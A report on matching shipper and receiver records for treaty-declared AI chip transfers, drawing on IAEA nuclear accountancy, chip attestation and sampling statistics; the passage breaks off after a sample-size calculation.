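# Reconciling shipper and receiver records for transfers of declared AI chips

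## What is being reconciled, and why would a treaty need it?

Reconciling shipper and receiver records means comparing the lists of what one site sent and what another received, then explaining or escalating any mismatch. Nuclear inspectors do this routinely. When one plant sends uranium to another, each reports a quantity, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, examines the gap between the two figures, called the shipper/receiver difference. The same comparison could apply to AI chips if states agreed to declare the ones they hold, because some could go missing as they move between declared sites.

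No such treaty is in force. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found the international proposals still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and conceded that the political will to adopt it does not exist. Chip accounts between states exist only as proposals, and most of the detail on transfers has yet to be written.

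### Chips, boards, servers and racks

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Few companies design and make these chips, but many more handle them on the way to the customer. Nvidia designs the vast majority, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic. A packaging plant joins the logic to stacks of fast memory, and an assembler mounts the result on a circuit board, often with seven others. The board goes into a server, a metal chassis with ordinary processors and network cards, and the servers go into a rack, a cabinet roughly the size of a wardrobe. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a single rack of 72 chips, linked so closely that they can work as one machine. Some customers buy from Nvidia directly, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip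 Exports* (2026) also describes sales through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and through distributors and resellers.

The nesting complicates accounting because a carrier's paperwork counts racks or crates, while a treaty would count chips. A rack can arrive on time and undamaged but with a board missing. However, chips are separate objects, so the number missing is always a whole number, and nobody has to estimate how much of the consignment stuck to the pipes, as with uranium in solution.

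Chips also differ in speed, so the proposals need a common unit. The MIRI draft uses the H100-equivalent, a chip's computing performance as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. The draft sets the H100's speed at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives the H100's "total processing performance" of 15,824.

### What a state would declare

Most of the draft's duties apply to a "covered chip cluster", which is any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if a link faster than 25 gigabits per second joins their machines, or if they share work over a network. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at these limits. Three in one building exceed them, as does a single NVL72 rack.

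There are two reasons for setting the number at 16. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. They are also slow enough to be fairly safe. Running at half their capacity in a low-precision format, they would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the total above which the draft bans a training run. Scher and colleagues say their numbers are guesses.

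Once the agreement enters into force, each state has 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into facilities declared to the treaty's technical body, and submit a register of the chips. The register gives the chips' location, type and quantity, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". The state must then update it at least every 90 days. From here on, a declared chip is one that its holder has reported and that has an entry in a register like this one.

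During the first 120 days, large data centres can stay where they are, but some smaller clusters will have to move out of buildings that no register covers yet. There will be no shipper's record to compare with those deliveries. Reconciliation can start only when both shipper and receiver keep records, so in this phase the draft relies on document checks, on-site inspection and inspectors who accompany the domestic authorities.

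### The gap between two sets of books

In an invented example that this report will use again, an operator ships declared chips in lots of 1,152, or 16 racks of 72. It sends 250 shipments a year, about one every working day, for a total of 288,000 chips. At the draft's 2025 price for H100s, each shipment would be worth about $36 million and the year's shipments about $9 billion.

Suppose a shipper records sending 1,152 chips and the receiver records 1,140 arriving. The shipper subtracts 1,152 from its inventory and the receiver adds 1,140, so an inspector at either site would find the number of chips its books predict. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors catalogue chip identifiers at data centres and match them to the declared inventory. Both sites would pass this check. The only trace of the twelve missing chips would be the discrepancy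 between two lists that no one has yet compared. The books would look the same whether a thief took the chips from the truck, the shipper never loaded them, or the receiver removed them on arrival.

A central register with serial numbers would hold the same trace, but somebody would have to look for it, and the timing of updates makes that harder. At 250 shipments a year, about 62 shipments carrying some 71,000 chips leave between one 90-day update and the next. If each spends five days in transit (again an invented figure), then on an average day around 3,900 chips are legitimately in neither site's inventory. Twelve stolen chips look the same as these until they are overdue. This is why reconciliation needs a transit account, a list of chips that the shipper has sent and the receiver has not yet confirmed.

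Twelve missing H100s would barely matter on the draft's own terms, because they fall short of a covered cluster. Seventeen would be enough, and an operator in the example who lost one chip from every fourteenth shipment would reach that number within the year. Even then, a cluster of 17 would need nearly two years to reach the banned total of 10^24 operations. Under the same assumptions about speed and utilisation, one missing rack of 72 would take a little over five months, and a whole missing shipment about ten days. These times count each chip as a single H100, so they would be shorter for newer, faster chips.

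Percentages are misleading here because, as Scher and colleagues argue, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only on their share of the world's stock. An operator who could account for 99.9 percent of the example's annual traffic would still have 288 chips unaccounted for, or four full racks.

Lost or stolen chips are also hard to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that they have no notable physical attributes and are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. The MIRI draft is optimistic that intelligence services could locate a data centre of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, is unsure about one of 1,000, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. A stolen rack of H100-class chips would fall in that last range. The handover between two declared sites is probably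 the easiest point at which to notice that the rack is missing.

### What the proposals say about transfers

The MIRI draft is the broadest. A state must give the technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and the body must approve the transfer before it happens. Inspectors may watch the transfer. For international transfers, the sending and receiving states coordinate with the body "on routing, custody, and receipt". Newly made chips are tracked from fabrication until they are installed in a declared cluster. The body "may" also demand chain-of-custody records, which document who held the chips at each stage.

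Articles V and VI, which contain these rules, do not require the receiver to file a list of what arrived. They also set no deadline for such a list and name nobody to compare it with the shipper's. Scher and colleagues leave much detail to annexes that negotiators would write later, and a matching procedure would fit naturally in one, but it is a large omission. And where serial numbers are not "available", the two ends could compare only types and totals, so they would miss a swap of one chip for another of the same model.

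Scher and Thiergart, surveying verification methods a year earlier, describe a registry in which owners record their chips and where they are. They think states could build it in under a year. A sale triggers an update with the new owner and location, but they leave open what happens when a company moves chips between its own data centres. They describe chain of custody in one sentence, as firms documenting the transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. They also note that an adversary can defeat a basic serial number, which would be a problem for later matching. They prefer an identity secured inside the chip, for instance by a secret key.

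*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. The latest holder in the chain of custody would be responsible for any missing chip, and random audits would check the chain. This is a sensible incentive, but it depends on reconciliation. If the shipper reports a transfer on Monday and the receiver says on Friday that 12 of the chips never arrived, the latest holder cannot be identified without a record from each end and an agreed moment at which custody passes.

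Other proposals use different checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every high-performance chip at manufacture and having customs officers check shipments against the registry. This would help against smuggling but not with domestic moves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a hypothetical regime, explicitly not a policy suggestion, in which chip factories file accountancy reports and inspectors look for diversion. Ansari likens chip registries to nuclear material accountancy and rates them near-term, requiring engineering rather than fundamental research. The entry describes unique identifiers and a record of each chip from fabrication to destruction, but it doesn't include comparing two parties' accounts of the same delivery, which is a good part of what makes nuclear accountancy work.

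*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats the sharing of AI chips between states as one example within five families of possible agreement, and judges it verifiable today with political limitations. The limitation it stresses is that the sending state has to find the risk of misuse after delivery tolerable. Whether all the chips arrived is a smaller question, but it comes first. The report also makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so that small sites need governing as well as large ones. If that is right, small losses in transit matter more, because a diverter would not need to gather the chips in one place.

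A treaty might try to replace record matching with inspectors who escort every shipment, or with chips that report their own location. For the operator in the example, the first option means an escort every working day. As for the second, Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected development to take another two to five years. Even a perfect mechanism would not work in transit, because it needs a powered chip and a chip in a crate is switched off. It could confirm arrival, which would improve the receiver's record more than replace it.

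The closest thing to a comparison of shipper and receiver records comes from export control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that auditors take a random sample of exported chips and trace each through its documents, from contracts and shipping manifests to the intake records of the facility that received it. The paper says that tracing every chip this way is not feasible, because the trail crosses several jurisdictions and many intermediaries. This objection is serious for ordinary commerce but weaker for transfers between two declared sites, where both parties must already give the treaty body a list and nobody has to get paperwork from a reseller. How much weaker depends on whether the server builders and distributors in between must also keep accounts. Article VI of the MIRI draft suggests that they would, since it extends monitoring to assembly, sale and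 installation.

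## How does nuclear accountancy treat a difference between what was sent and what arrived?

Nuclear operators, who have worked under international safeguards agreements since 1972, have a settled routine for deliveries where the shipper's and receiver's figures differ. They record the difference as a separate, dated entry in their accounts, then work out whether it is larger than measurement error could explain.

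### What counts as a shipper/receiver difference

A shipper/receiver difference (SRD) is the difference between the amount of nuclear material in a batch "as stated by" the shipping area and the amount "as measured at" the receiving one. This definition comes from paragraph 114 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for the safeguards agreements that states sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) reproduces it.

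A batch is any portion of material that a single set of measurements describes, such as one cylinder of uranium gas or twenty drums of the same powder. The "area" is a material balance area, usually a whole plant, whose operator must be able to measure everything that crosses the boundary and take stock of everything inside. In the glossary's example, a shipper declares 100 kg in a drum of uranium dioxide, the receiver measures 95 kg, and the SRD is 100 − 95 = 5 kg. A positive SRD means an apparent loss. Scales err in both directions, so an SRD can also be negative.

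The definition compares the shipper's stated figure with the receiver's measurement, so a receiver who copies the shipper's figure will never find a difference. The accounts therefore also record where each figure came from. An operator marks a batch M if the figure rests on its own measurement, and uses other letters if it took the measurement from elsewhere. But M can also cover a partial measurement. A receiver who weighs the uranium but accepts the shipper's figure for its enrichment (the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) still enters M.

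### One drum through the books

Under the rules in the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), the receiver reports the receipt at the shipper's value. If its own measurement differs, it reports the shipper/receiver difference (SRD) as a separate inventory change, dated to the day it determined the difference, not the day of arrival.

The table follows the glossary's drum through a receiving plant's ledger. Apart from the 100 and the 95, the numbers and dates are invented.

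| Date | Entry | Change (kg) | Book inventory (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Opening physical inventory | | 1,000 |
| 28 March | Receipt, at the shipper's value | +100 | 1,100 |
| 6 April | Shipper/receiver difference | −5 | 1,095 |
| 15 June | Shipment of finished fuel | −300 | 795 |

This indirect method keeps the two sites' books consistent. The shipper has subtracted 100 kg and the receiver has added 100 kg, so the two entries cancel, and the 5 kg difference is recorded as a deliberate adjustment that somebody has to sign for. If the receiver had just entered 95 kg, the combined stock of the two plants would have dropped by 5 kg with no entry to account for it, which is how the twelve chips disappeared in the invented shipment.

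A state must report inventory changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred or were discovered. If 100 kg is recorded as received in March and a shortfall is found in April, the report of the receipt is due by 30 April and the report of the difference by 30 May. The IAEA could therefore have a record of the full 100 kg for a month before it learns of the shortfall. Domestic deadlines can be much shorter. In the United States, the shipper must file its transaction report by the close of the next working day, and the receiver must file within ten days of delivery.

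Before a transfer, the operator informs its state authority, which notifies the IAEA. When a cylinder of feed material arrives at a fuel plant, the receiver weighs it, calculates and evaluates the shipper-receiver difference (SRD), and then accepts the cylinder or arranges to send it back. The option to refuse matters because the receiver has the most leverage before it signs.

### Why the difference must stay out of the plant's own balance

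A plant also has to reconcile its books with its own shelves. The book inventory at any moment is

book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases

with any SRD included among the changes. From time to time, commonly once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, measuring what is actually there. The gap is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

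PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. If the plant in the table takes stock on 31 August and finds 793 kg, its MUF is 795 − 793 = 2 kg. If it had left the receipt at 100 kg without measuring the drum, its MUF would be 7 kg, and nobody could tell how much of the 7 kg had gone missing in transit and how much inside the plant.

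MUF is also noisy, because powder sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has some error. The IAEA handbook treats MUF as an estimate of what might have been available for diversion, which does not by itself prove diversion. In the 1970s the IAEA set the uncertainty expected of a balance in normal operation, from 0.2 percent of the material for an enrichment plant to 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 percent for a waste store. For a uranium fuel plant it is 0.3 percent, so a balance of 1,000 kg has a standard deviation of 3 kg. A shortfall of 5 kg is conspicuous in a 100 kg drum, but in that plant's balance it is less than two standard deviations and would probably pass as measurement error.

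The handbook therefore suggests that a fuel fabrication plant divide itself into three accounting areas: a store for incoming material, the process area, and a store for finished product. The incoming cylinder stays in the first store until the receiver settles any shipper-receiver difference (SRD). It then enters the process area at the settled value, so a loss in transit cannot be mistaken for a process loss. The balance for the process area is also more sensitive because it excludes large stocks of closed containers that an inspector can count.

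### The American two-part test

International rules do not fix the size at which a difference becomes a problem. The IAEA expects each state authority to set its own limits and procedures, and wants a special report in extreme cases. The United States publishes its limits in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (1985). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants, enforces them. The amounts below are from the text in force in June 2026.

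For ordinary reactor fuel, section 74.31 requires a plant to resolve a difference only if it exceeds both twice the standard error of the comparison and 500 grams of uranium-235. Licensees with more dangerous material must apply the same kind of test, with different fixed amounts.

| Section | Typical material | Fixed amount, besides twice the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 74.31 | Uranium enriched to less than 10 percent | 500 g of uranium-235 |
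| 74.43 | Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent; small amounts of plutonium | 300 g of uranium-235, or 200 g of plutonium or uranium-233 |
| 74.59 | 5 kg or more of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium; 2 kg or more of plutonium | 50 g or 0.5 percent of the amount, whichever is larger |

A plant has to investigate a difference only if it exceeds both the limit based on the standard error and the fixed amount. With the standard error alone, a plant with very precise scales would have to explain trivial differences. With the fixed amount alone, a plant that receives very large shipments would keep investigating differences caused by its own instruments. The drawback of requiring both is that a plant need not investigate a real loss that falls below either limit.

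The last row is stricter than the others only for small quantities. Half a percent of a 10 kg lot is 50 g, a tenth of what a reactor fuel plant may leave unresolved, but half a percent of 300 kg is 1,500 g, three times the plant's allowance. A 300 kg consignment of highly enriched uranium would be extraordinary. The licensee has to check individual containers or lots as well as the whole shipment, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A 650 g shortfall spread evenly over thirty 10 kg lots is about 22 g per lot, so it stays under the limit for each lot and for the shipment. The regulation partly addresses this with a separate limit on the sum of differences over six months.

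### Where the limit of error comes from

The limit of error is twice the standard error of the difference. To calculate it, an operator needs to know how wrong its instruments can be, and they can be wrong in two ways.

Random error changes from one measurement to the next. If an analyst tests the same powder four times, the results will vary, and averaging them reduces the error. Systematic error is the same every time. A scale calibrated against a slightly light standard weight reads heavy for every cylinder, and repeating the weighing does not reduce the error.

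Coleman (2023), in *Uncertain to Unambiguous*, a calculation note from the fuel manufacturer Westinghouse, sets out how a plant combines the two. The amount of uranium-235 in a cylinder is the product of three measurements: the net weight, the share of that weight that is uranium, and the share of the uranium that is uranium-235. Each has a random error r, which the operator repeats n times to reduce, and a systematic error s, all as percentages. For one site, the square of the total relative error is

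r₁²/n₁ + r₂²/n₂ + r₃²/n₃ + s₁² + s₂² + s₃²

Coleman attributes the systematic error to three sources: the scatter in the plant's routine measurements of known standards, the uncertainty on the standard's certificate, and the rounding of the scale's display. The contribution from scatter shrinks as the plant accumulates measurements. A scale that reads to the nearest Δ adds the usual rounding variance of Δ²/12.

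The operator multiplies the relative error by the mass to get grams, does the same for the other site, and adds the two variances:

limit of error = 2 × √(shipper's variance + receiver's variance)

The receiver often does not know the shipper's errors. In that case, Coleman advises doubling the receiver's own variance, provided both plants use comparable equipment, and checking that assumption through audits.

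For example, a shipment of 6 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 percent contains 300 kg of uranium-235. If each of the three measurements has a random error of 0.04 percent and the receiver makes each one four times, each random term is 0.04²/4 = 0.0004, and the three add up to 0.0012. If the systematic errors are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 percent, their squares add up to 0.0038. The total is 0.0050 for the receiver and, if the shipper measures equally well, 0.0100 for both. The square root is a combined relative error of 0.1 percent, or 300 g of uranium-235. The limit of error is twice that, 600 g.

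Under section 74.31, the plant need not resolve a difference of 550 g because, although it exceeds the fixed 500 g, instrument error could account for it. A difference of 650 g exceeds both 500 g and the amount that instrument error could explain, so the plant has to find the cause.

With these errors, the limit of error equals 500 g for a 250 kg shipment. The limit of error sets the threshold for what a plant must resolve in larger shipments, and the fixed amount sets it in smaller ones. A 60 kg shipment would have a limit of error of only 120 g. A gap of 400 g would then be more than six standard errors, which is very hard to explain by measurement error, but section 74.31 would still not require anyone to resolve it.

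Even if both sites repeated every measurement until the random errors were negligible, the systematic errors would leave a limit of about 520 g. To go lower, the sites would need better standards and calibration.

The limit also detects theft less reliably than it sounds. If the errors follow the normal distribution and a thief removes exactly 600 g from the 300 kg shipment, the measured difference will exceed the limit only half the time. The theft has to be about 1.1 kg for the difference to have a 95 percent chance of exceeding the limit. About one in 44 shipments with no theft will also show an apparent loss larger than the limit of error. A plant that receives 250 shipments a year should therefore expect five or six false alarms, which is a large part of the case for having a fixed amount as well.

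The calculation assumes that the stated errors are honest and complete. Coleman states that it treats measurement uncertainty as the only cause of a difference, so that a clerical mistake, an uncorrected bias or a theft will stand out. An operator that overstated its errors would widen its own limit and could hide a larger discrepancy within it. The IAEA has some protection against this, because it publishes target values for the accuracy that ordinary industrial laboratories should reach and compares operators' measurement systems with them.

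Plants may do more than the regulation requires. At the plant Coleman describes, staff investigate any batch or shipment that exceeds its limit of error, and they put the most effort into the riskiest differences. They use the 500 g threshold to judge how serious an anomaly is. According to Coleman, differences for single batches rarely reach it, even when the batches are very large. The plant pursues any confirmed loss and notifies the NRC, whatever the amount.

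### Items and bulk

Limits of error apply to bulk accounting, which covers liquids, gases, powders and other material that an operator has to weigh and sample. Item accounting covers individually identifiable objects, such as fuel assemblies or closed drums. The IAEA calls a site an item facility if all its nuclear material is in this form and nobody alters the items while they are there. Most reactors are item facilities. Inspectors there count the items, read their identification numbers, check that they are intact, and sometimes measure them from outside.

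In a bulk plant, some material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal, and an operator who reported exactly zero every year would look suspicious. In an item facility, MUF should be zero, and any other figure points to a problem that needs investigating, typically a mistake in the accounts. According to the handbook, such sites should have no measurement difficulties apart from clerical errors.

SRDs also mostly disappear at power reactors. Operators book the shipper's values instead of cutting open new fuel to measure its uranium, so there is normally no second figure to compare with the first. The receiver confirms that the right assemblies arrived intact. A specimen form in the handbook covers 70 items leaving a power plant, with one line for each item's identity number and its weights of uranium and plutonium. The bottom of the form has the shipper's date and signature, and blank spaces for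 the receiver's date, signature and SRD.

Nuclear accountancy treats material as an item if it is individually identified in the accounts, whatever its physical form. Fuel pellets are countable, but the IAEA classes large numbers of them as bulk material because nobody identifies each one. Powder becomes an item once an operator closes it in a numbered drum. Inspectors get the benefits of item accounting only if somebody numbers the objects and keeps the numbers attached to them.

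### What carries over to chips

Chips seem well suited to item accounting because they are countable and manufacturers can give each one a unique identity. A complete count of a shipment has no standard error, so the statistical half of the American test does not apply. For the shipment that arrived twelve chips short, the SRD is 12, and measurement error cannot explain it. People can still miscount, mistype a serial number or mistake a rack of 72 for a full one, but rechecking resolves these clerical errors.

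The fixed half of the test would be a poor model for a chip treaty. The MIRI draft does not treat a set of 16 H100s as a covered cluster, so a negotiator might propose to ignore gaps of up to 16 chips per shipment. Over the 250 shipments in the example, that would allow up to 4,000 chips a year to go missing without anyone having to resolve a gap. Nuclear regulators tolerate a fixed amount partly because they cannot measure much more precisely, a reason that would not apply to chips.

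The bookkeeping transfers more easily:

- The receiver could book all 1,152 chips at the shipper's figure and then enter a separate difference of 12, with its own date. This would put the missing chips in the accounts.
- A holding area for newly arrived crates would do the job of the fuel plant's first store. Staff would settle the delivery there, before they installed the chips in a hall where technicians move and replace boards every week.
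- The IAEA prefers the receiving state to report a batch under the identity that the shipping state gave it, and wants the states to agree beforehand on the point at which responsibility passes. Belfield's rule about the latest holder of a missing chip needs such a point.
- American regulators already use a conversion that resembles the H100-equivalent. To add different materials together, they count a gram of plutonium or uranium-233 as 2.5 grams of uranium-235.

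For chips, the nuclear definition of an SRD would need an addition because it compares only quantities. If a shipper sends 1,152 chips and the receiver finds 1,152, one of which has the wrong serial number, the SRD is zero, even though one chip on the shipper's list has not arrived and one that arrived is not on the shipper's list. A chip system would have to compare identities line by line, as the specimen form for the 70 reactor items allows, and treat a swap as a discrepancy even when the totals match.

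The two cases also differ in scale. That form has 70 lines, while a single shipment in the chip example would have 1,152. A year of shipments would come to 288,000 identities at each end, which is routine for a database but too many for inspectors to check by hand.

Chips also leave service in ways that uranium does not, because some fail and all become obsolete within years. Nuclear accounts have a category for material that an operator has measured and then disposed of in a way that rules out further nuclear use. Chip accounts would need an equivalent category that requires evidence of destruction, so that an operator could not write off a missing chip as a broken one.

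The largest gap in the analogy is that chips, unlike uranium and plutonium, are not radioactive. Radioactivity lets inspectors estimate the plutonium in a sample from the heat it gives off, for example, without opening it. Border guards can also look for smuggled material with radiation detectors, although shielding makes highly enriched uranium hard to find. A state that loses track of plutonium in transit therefore has some chance of finding it at a checkpoint, but the chance is much smaller for chips.

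The same gap weakens the receiver's side of the comparison. A laboratory that finds 95 kg in the drum has measured the uranium itself, whatever the shipper's label says. A clerk who scans the serial number on a chip has only read the label, which a thief who replaced the chip could have copied. To measure a chip in the sense that a laboratory measures uranium, the receiver has to plug it in and get a response from it.

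## What can each end record about a chip, and how many chips must the receiver test?

The shipper and the receiver can each record a delivery of chips by counting the cartons, scanning the serial number printed on each chip, reading that number electronically, or making each chip answer a cryptographic challenge. Each method takes more work than the one before and is harder to fake. The two ends can compare only what both of them recorded. If the shipper challenges every chip and the receiver only counts cartons, they can compare only the number of cartons.

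### Cartons and labels

Counting the example's 16 racks costs almost nothing. It would expose a stolen crate, but not twelve chips taken from inside the racks.

Each serial number identifies a single chip. According to Nvidia's (2023) customer instructions, every one of its GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip it sells for AI) has a visible sticker with a serial number and a bar code. A clerk could scan all the stickers and compare the resulting list with the shipper's to find which twelve chips are missing.

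In a rack, however, the stickers are inside the servers. If a clerk scans the bar code on the cabinet and lets the software fill in the numbers of the 72 chips that should be inside, the clerk has recorded only the cabinet's number and copied the chips' numbers.

Even a careful scan reads only labels, which a thief could have copied or moved to dummy servers. Both ends' lists would still match.

### Serial numbers read electronically

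Once a server is running, the nvidia-smi command lists the serial number of every Nvidia GPU in it. Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to manage the machine remotely. Some controllers can list the serial numbers too, but Nvidia warns that others cannot, and that some servers have no controller.

An electronic reading catches a copied sticker on an empty board, because there is no chip to read. It also catches typing errors. It is weaker against an insider, because the clerk relies on software running on a machine that somebody at the site controls. Anyone who can alter the driver or the controller's firmware can make the machine display any number.

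A register would also have to define what each number identifies. If one site filed board numbers and the other filed GPU identifiers, every line of their lists would disagree. Nvidia's manual for the command calls the serial number the "board serial number" and lists a separate identifier, the UUID, for the GPU. In Nvidia's sample output for one kind of controller, a baseboard and one of the GPUs have the same serial number, though that may be just a placeholder.

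### Attestation, step by step

Attestation relies on a secret inside the chip instead of a number that anybody can copy. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into the silicon of each data-centre chip, and nobody can change the key afterwards.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how an H100 uses this key. Nvidia publishes few specifications, so they worked out much of the process by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip. Only one security processor inside the chip can read the key. The chip signs data with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the private key.

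A receiver would attest a chip as follows:

1. The receiver's computer generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip as a fresh challenge.
2. The chip already has a second key, the attestation key, which it derived at start-up from its built-in secret and from measurements of its firmware. The identity key has signed a certificate for this attestation key.
3. The chip returns a report that contains the nonce and 64 records, each with a cryptographic fingerprint of some piece of firmware or configuration. It signs the report with the attestation key.
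4. The computer checks a chain of five certificates, each of which vouches for the one before. They lead from the attestation key through the chip's identity, Nvidia's provisioning authority and the chip model to Nvidia's root certificate. The computer uses its own stored copy of the root, so that a corrupted driver cannot supply a false one.
5. The computer asks an online service run by Nvidia whether any of these certificates has been revoked.
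6. The computer checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the fingerprints with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for that version of the firmware and driver.

*EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same process for the H100's generation of chips. The software that Gu and colleagues studied checks the certificates before requesting the report, while *EnclaveX* puts the report first, but the order doesn't affect the result.

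The nonce ensures that the chip's report is new. Without it, a dishonest site could record a report, sell the chip and later present the recording to an inspector.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the output of a completed check, which in the current version has 31 entries for each GPU. They include whether the nonce matched, whether the signature was valid, whether a certificate has expired, the chip's model, and a unique identifier. None gives the chip's location.

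### What a valid answer leaves open

A valid report proves that a chip with a particular key answered a moment ago and that its firmware was in an approved state, but not that the chip is in the building. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation does not cover the machine's physical location. A server in the receiving hall could forward the challenge over the internet to a genuine chip in another country and pass the answer back.

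The receiver can prevent this by testing the chip on a bench with no other network connection. Staff can see the chip go into the bench, and the answer can only have come from that bench. They can then take the signed report out of the room on a drive, because another machine can check it later.

Several proposals add a separate location check for chips that are already installed. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours timing how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers at known places, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. It estimates that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method gives limited visibility until the chips are in use.

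A valid report also does not show that the chip is on the shipper's list. The unique identifier in the report differs from the number on the sticker, so the register must pair the two. The manufacturer is best placed to record this pairing, before the chip first leaves the factory. Without the pairing, a receiver could attest 1,152 genuine chips and still not know whether they were the ones the shipper sent.

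A determined state might try to extract the key from the silicon. Gu and colleagues put sophisticated physical attacks outside the system's threat model, and consider them difficult and likely to destroy the chip. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists robust protection against tampering, potentially by state-level attackers, as an open challenge. Ansari argues that a treaty does not need tamper-proof chips, only chips on which tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard IAEA inspectors work to. This seems right for deliveries, because a thief would have to extract a key from every chip he wanted to replace with a convincing fake.

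The last weakness is dependence on the manufacturer. Every certificate traces back to Nvidia, and Nvidia's cloud-based Remote Attestation Service collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU it checks. A state might not want an American company to have that list. Intel's attestation service forwards the evidence for Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia's service and returns an error if that service is unavailable, so using it does not remove the dependence.

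Nvidia also offers a verifier that customers run themselves, and its reference values are public, according to a wiki page of the IETF, which writes internet standards. A treaty body could therefore check reports on its own machines, but it would still need Nvidia to report which certificates it had revoked. There is much less public documentation for other companies' chips, and a register would need an equivalent identity from every maker whose chips it covers.

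| Record | What the receiver needs | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton count | A person at the loading dock | The expected number of packages arrived | Whether the packages are full |
| Printed serial number | A scanner and access to the inside of the servers | A label with that number arrived | Whether the right chip is behind the label |
| Serial number read electronically | Power, and a driver or management controller | The software displayed that number | Whether somebody altered the software |
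| Attestation | Power, a suitable host machine, and the manufacturer's certificates | A chip with that identity key has just answered, with approved firmware | Where the chip is |

### Keeping the receiver's record independent

As with uranium, a receiver who copies the shipper's record will never find a difference, and software makes copying easy. If the software loads the shipper's 1,152 serial numbers as expected arrivals and a clerk accepts them all with one button, the two records will match even if only 1,140 chips arrived.

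Receiving staff scan what arrived without seeing the shipper's serial numbers and save their list before the software compares it with the shipper's. They can know the expected total for planning, although a clerk who expects 1,152 may be tempted to make the count match.

American nuclear rules apply the same principle to people. The Code of Federal Regulations requires plants with the most dangerous material to have checks that would expose records falsified by any single employee, or by certain pairs of employees acting together. It also requires them to separate accounting from production, so that one person's work is a check on another's. Similarly, data centre technicians who are under pressure to install racks by a deadline should not also sign for them.

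Separation of duties is less effective when one company owns both ends of the transfer, such as when a cloud provider moves chips between its own data centres, because its managers could instruct both clerks. Somebody from outside has to make some of the measurements, and nuclear inspectors do this by sampling. Sanborn's *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification* describes how an authority such as the IAEA measures some of the items in a plant's accounts itself. Under a chip treaty, an inspector could pick the chips, supply the nonces and keep the reports.

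When Nvidia is the shipper, attestation depends on certificates from the same company whose delivery the receiver is checking. The receiver's physical count matters most in these deliveries because it is the only figure that does not come from Nvidia. In a transfer between two data-centre operators, the manufacturer is a third party, so its certificates are more useful.

### How many chips to test

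If staff scan every label, they can see immediately which chips are missing, without testing a sample. They test a sample to detect substitution, where the label is correct but the chip behind it is the wrong one or doesn't work.

Avenhaus and Canty (2009), in *Attributes Sampling*, treat this as a standard problem in verifying agreements: a party reports its stocks or transfers, and an inspector checks the report with a random sample. Each test has two outcomes, genuine or not. The number of tests is approximately

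n ≈ (N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of chips in the shipment, and D is the number of substituted chips the receiver wants to be able to detect. β is the probability that the sample will contain no substituted chips, and the receiver decides in advance what value to accept. For a 95 percent chance of detection, β is 0.05. The receiver rounds n up to a whole number.

The formula comes from multiplying the chances of missing each substitute. A random sample of n chips misses the first substitute with probability (N − n)/N. If it has missed that one, it misses the next with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on through D fractions. The fractions are nearly equal, so the approximation replaces each with the middle value, 1 − n/(N − (D − 1)/2). Raising this to the power D, setting the result equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

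For the example's shipment of 1,152 chips, eight of them substitutes, the receiver needs 1,148.5 × (1 − 0.05^(1/8)) = 1,148.5 × 0.3123 = 358.7, rounded up to 359 tests.

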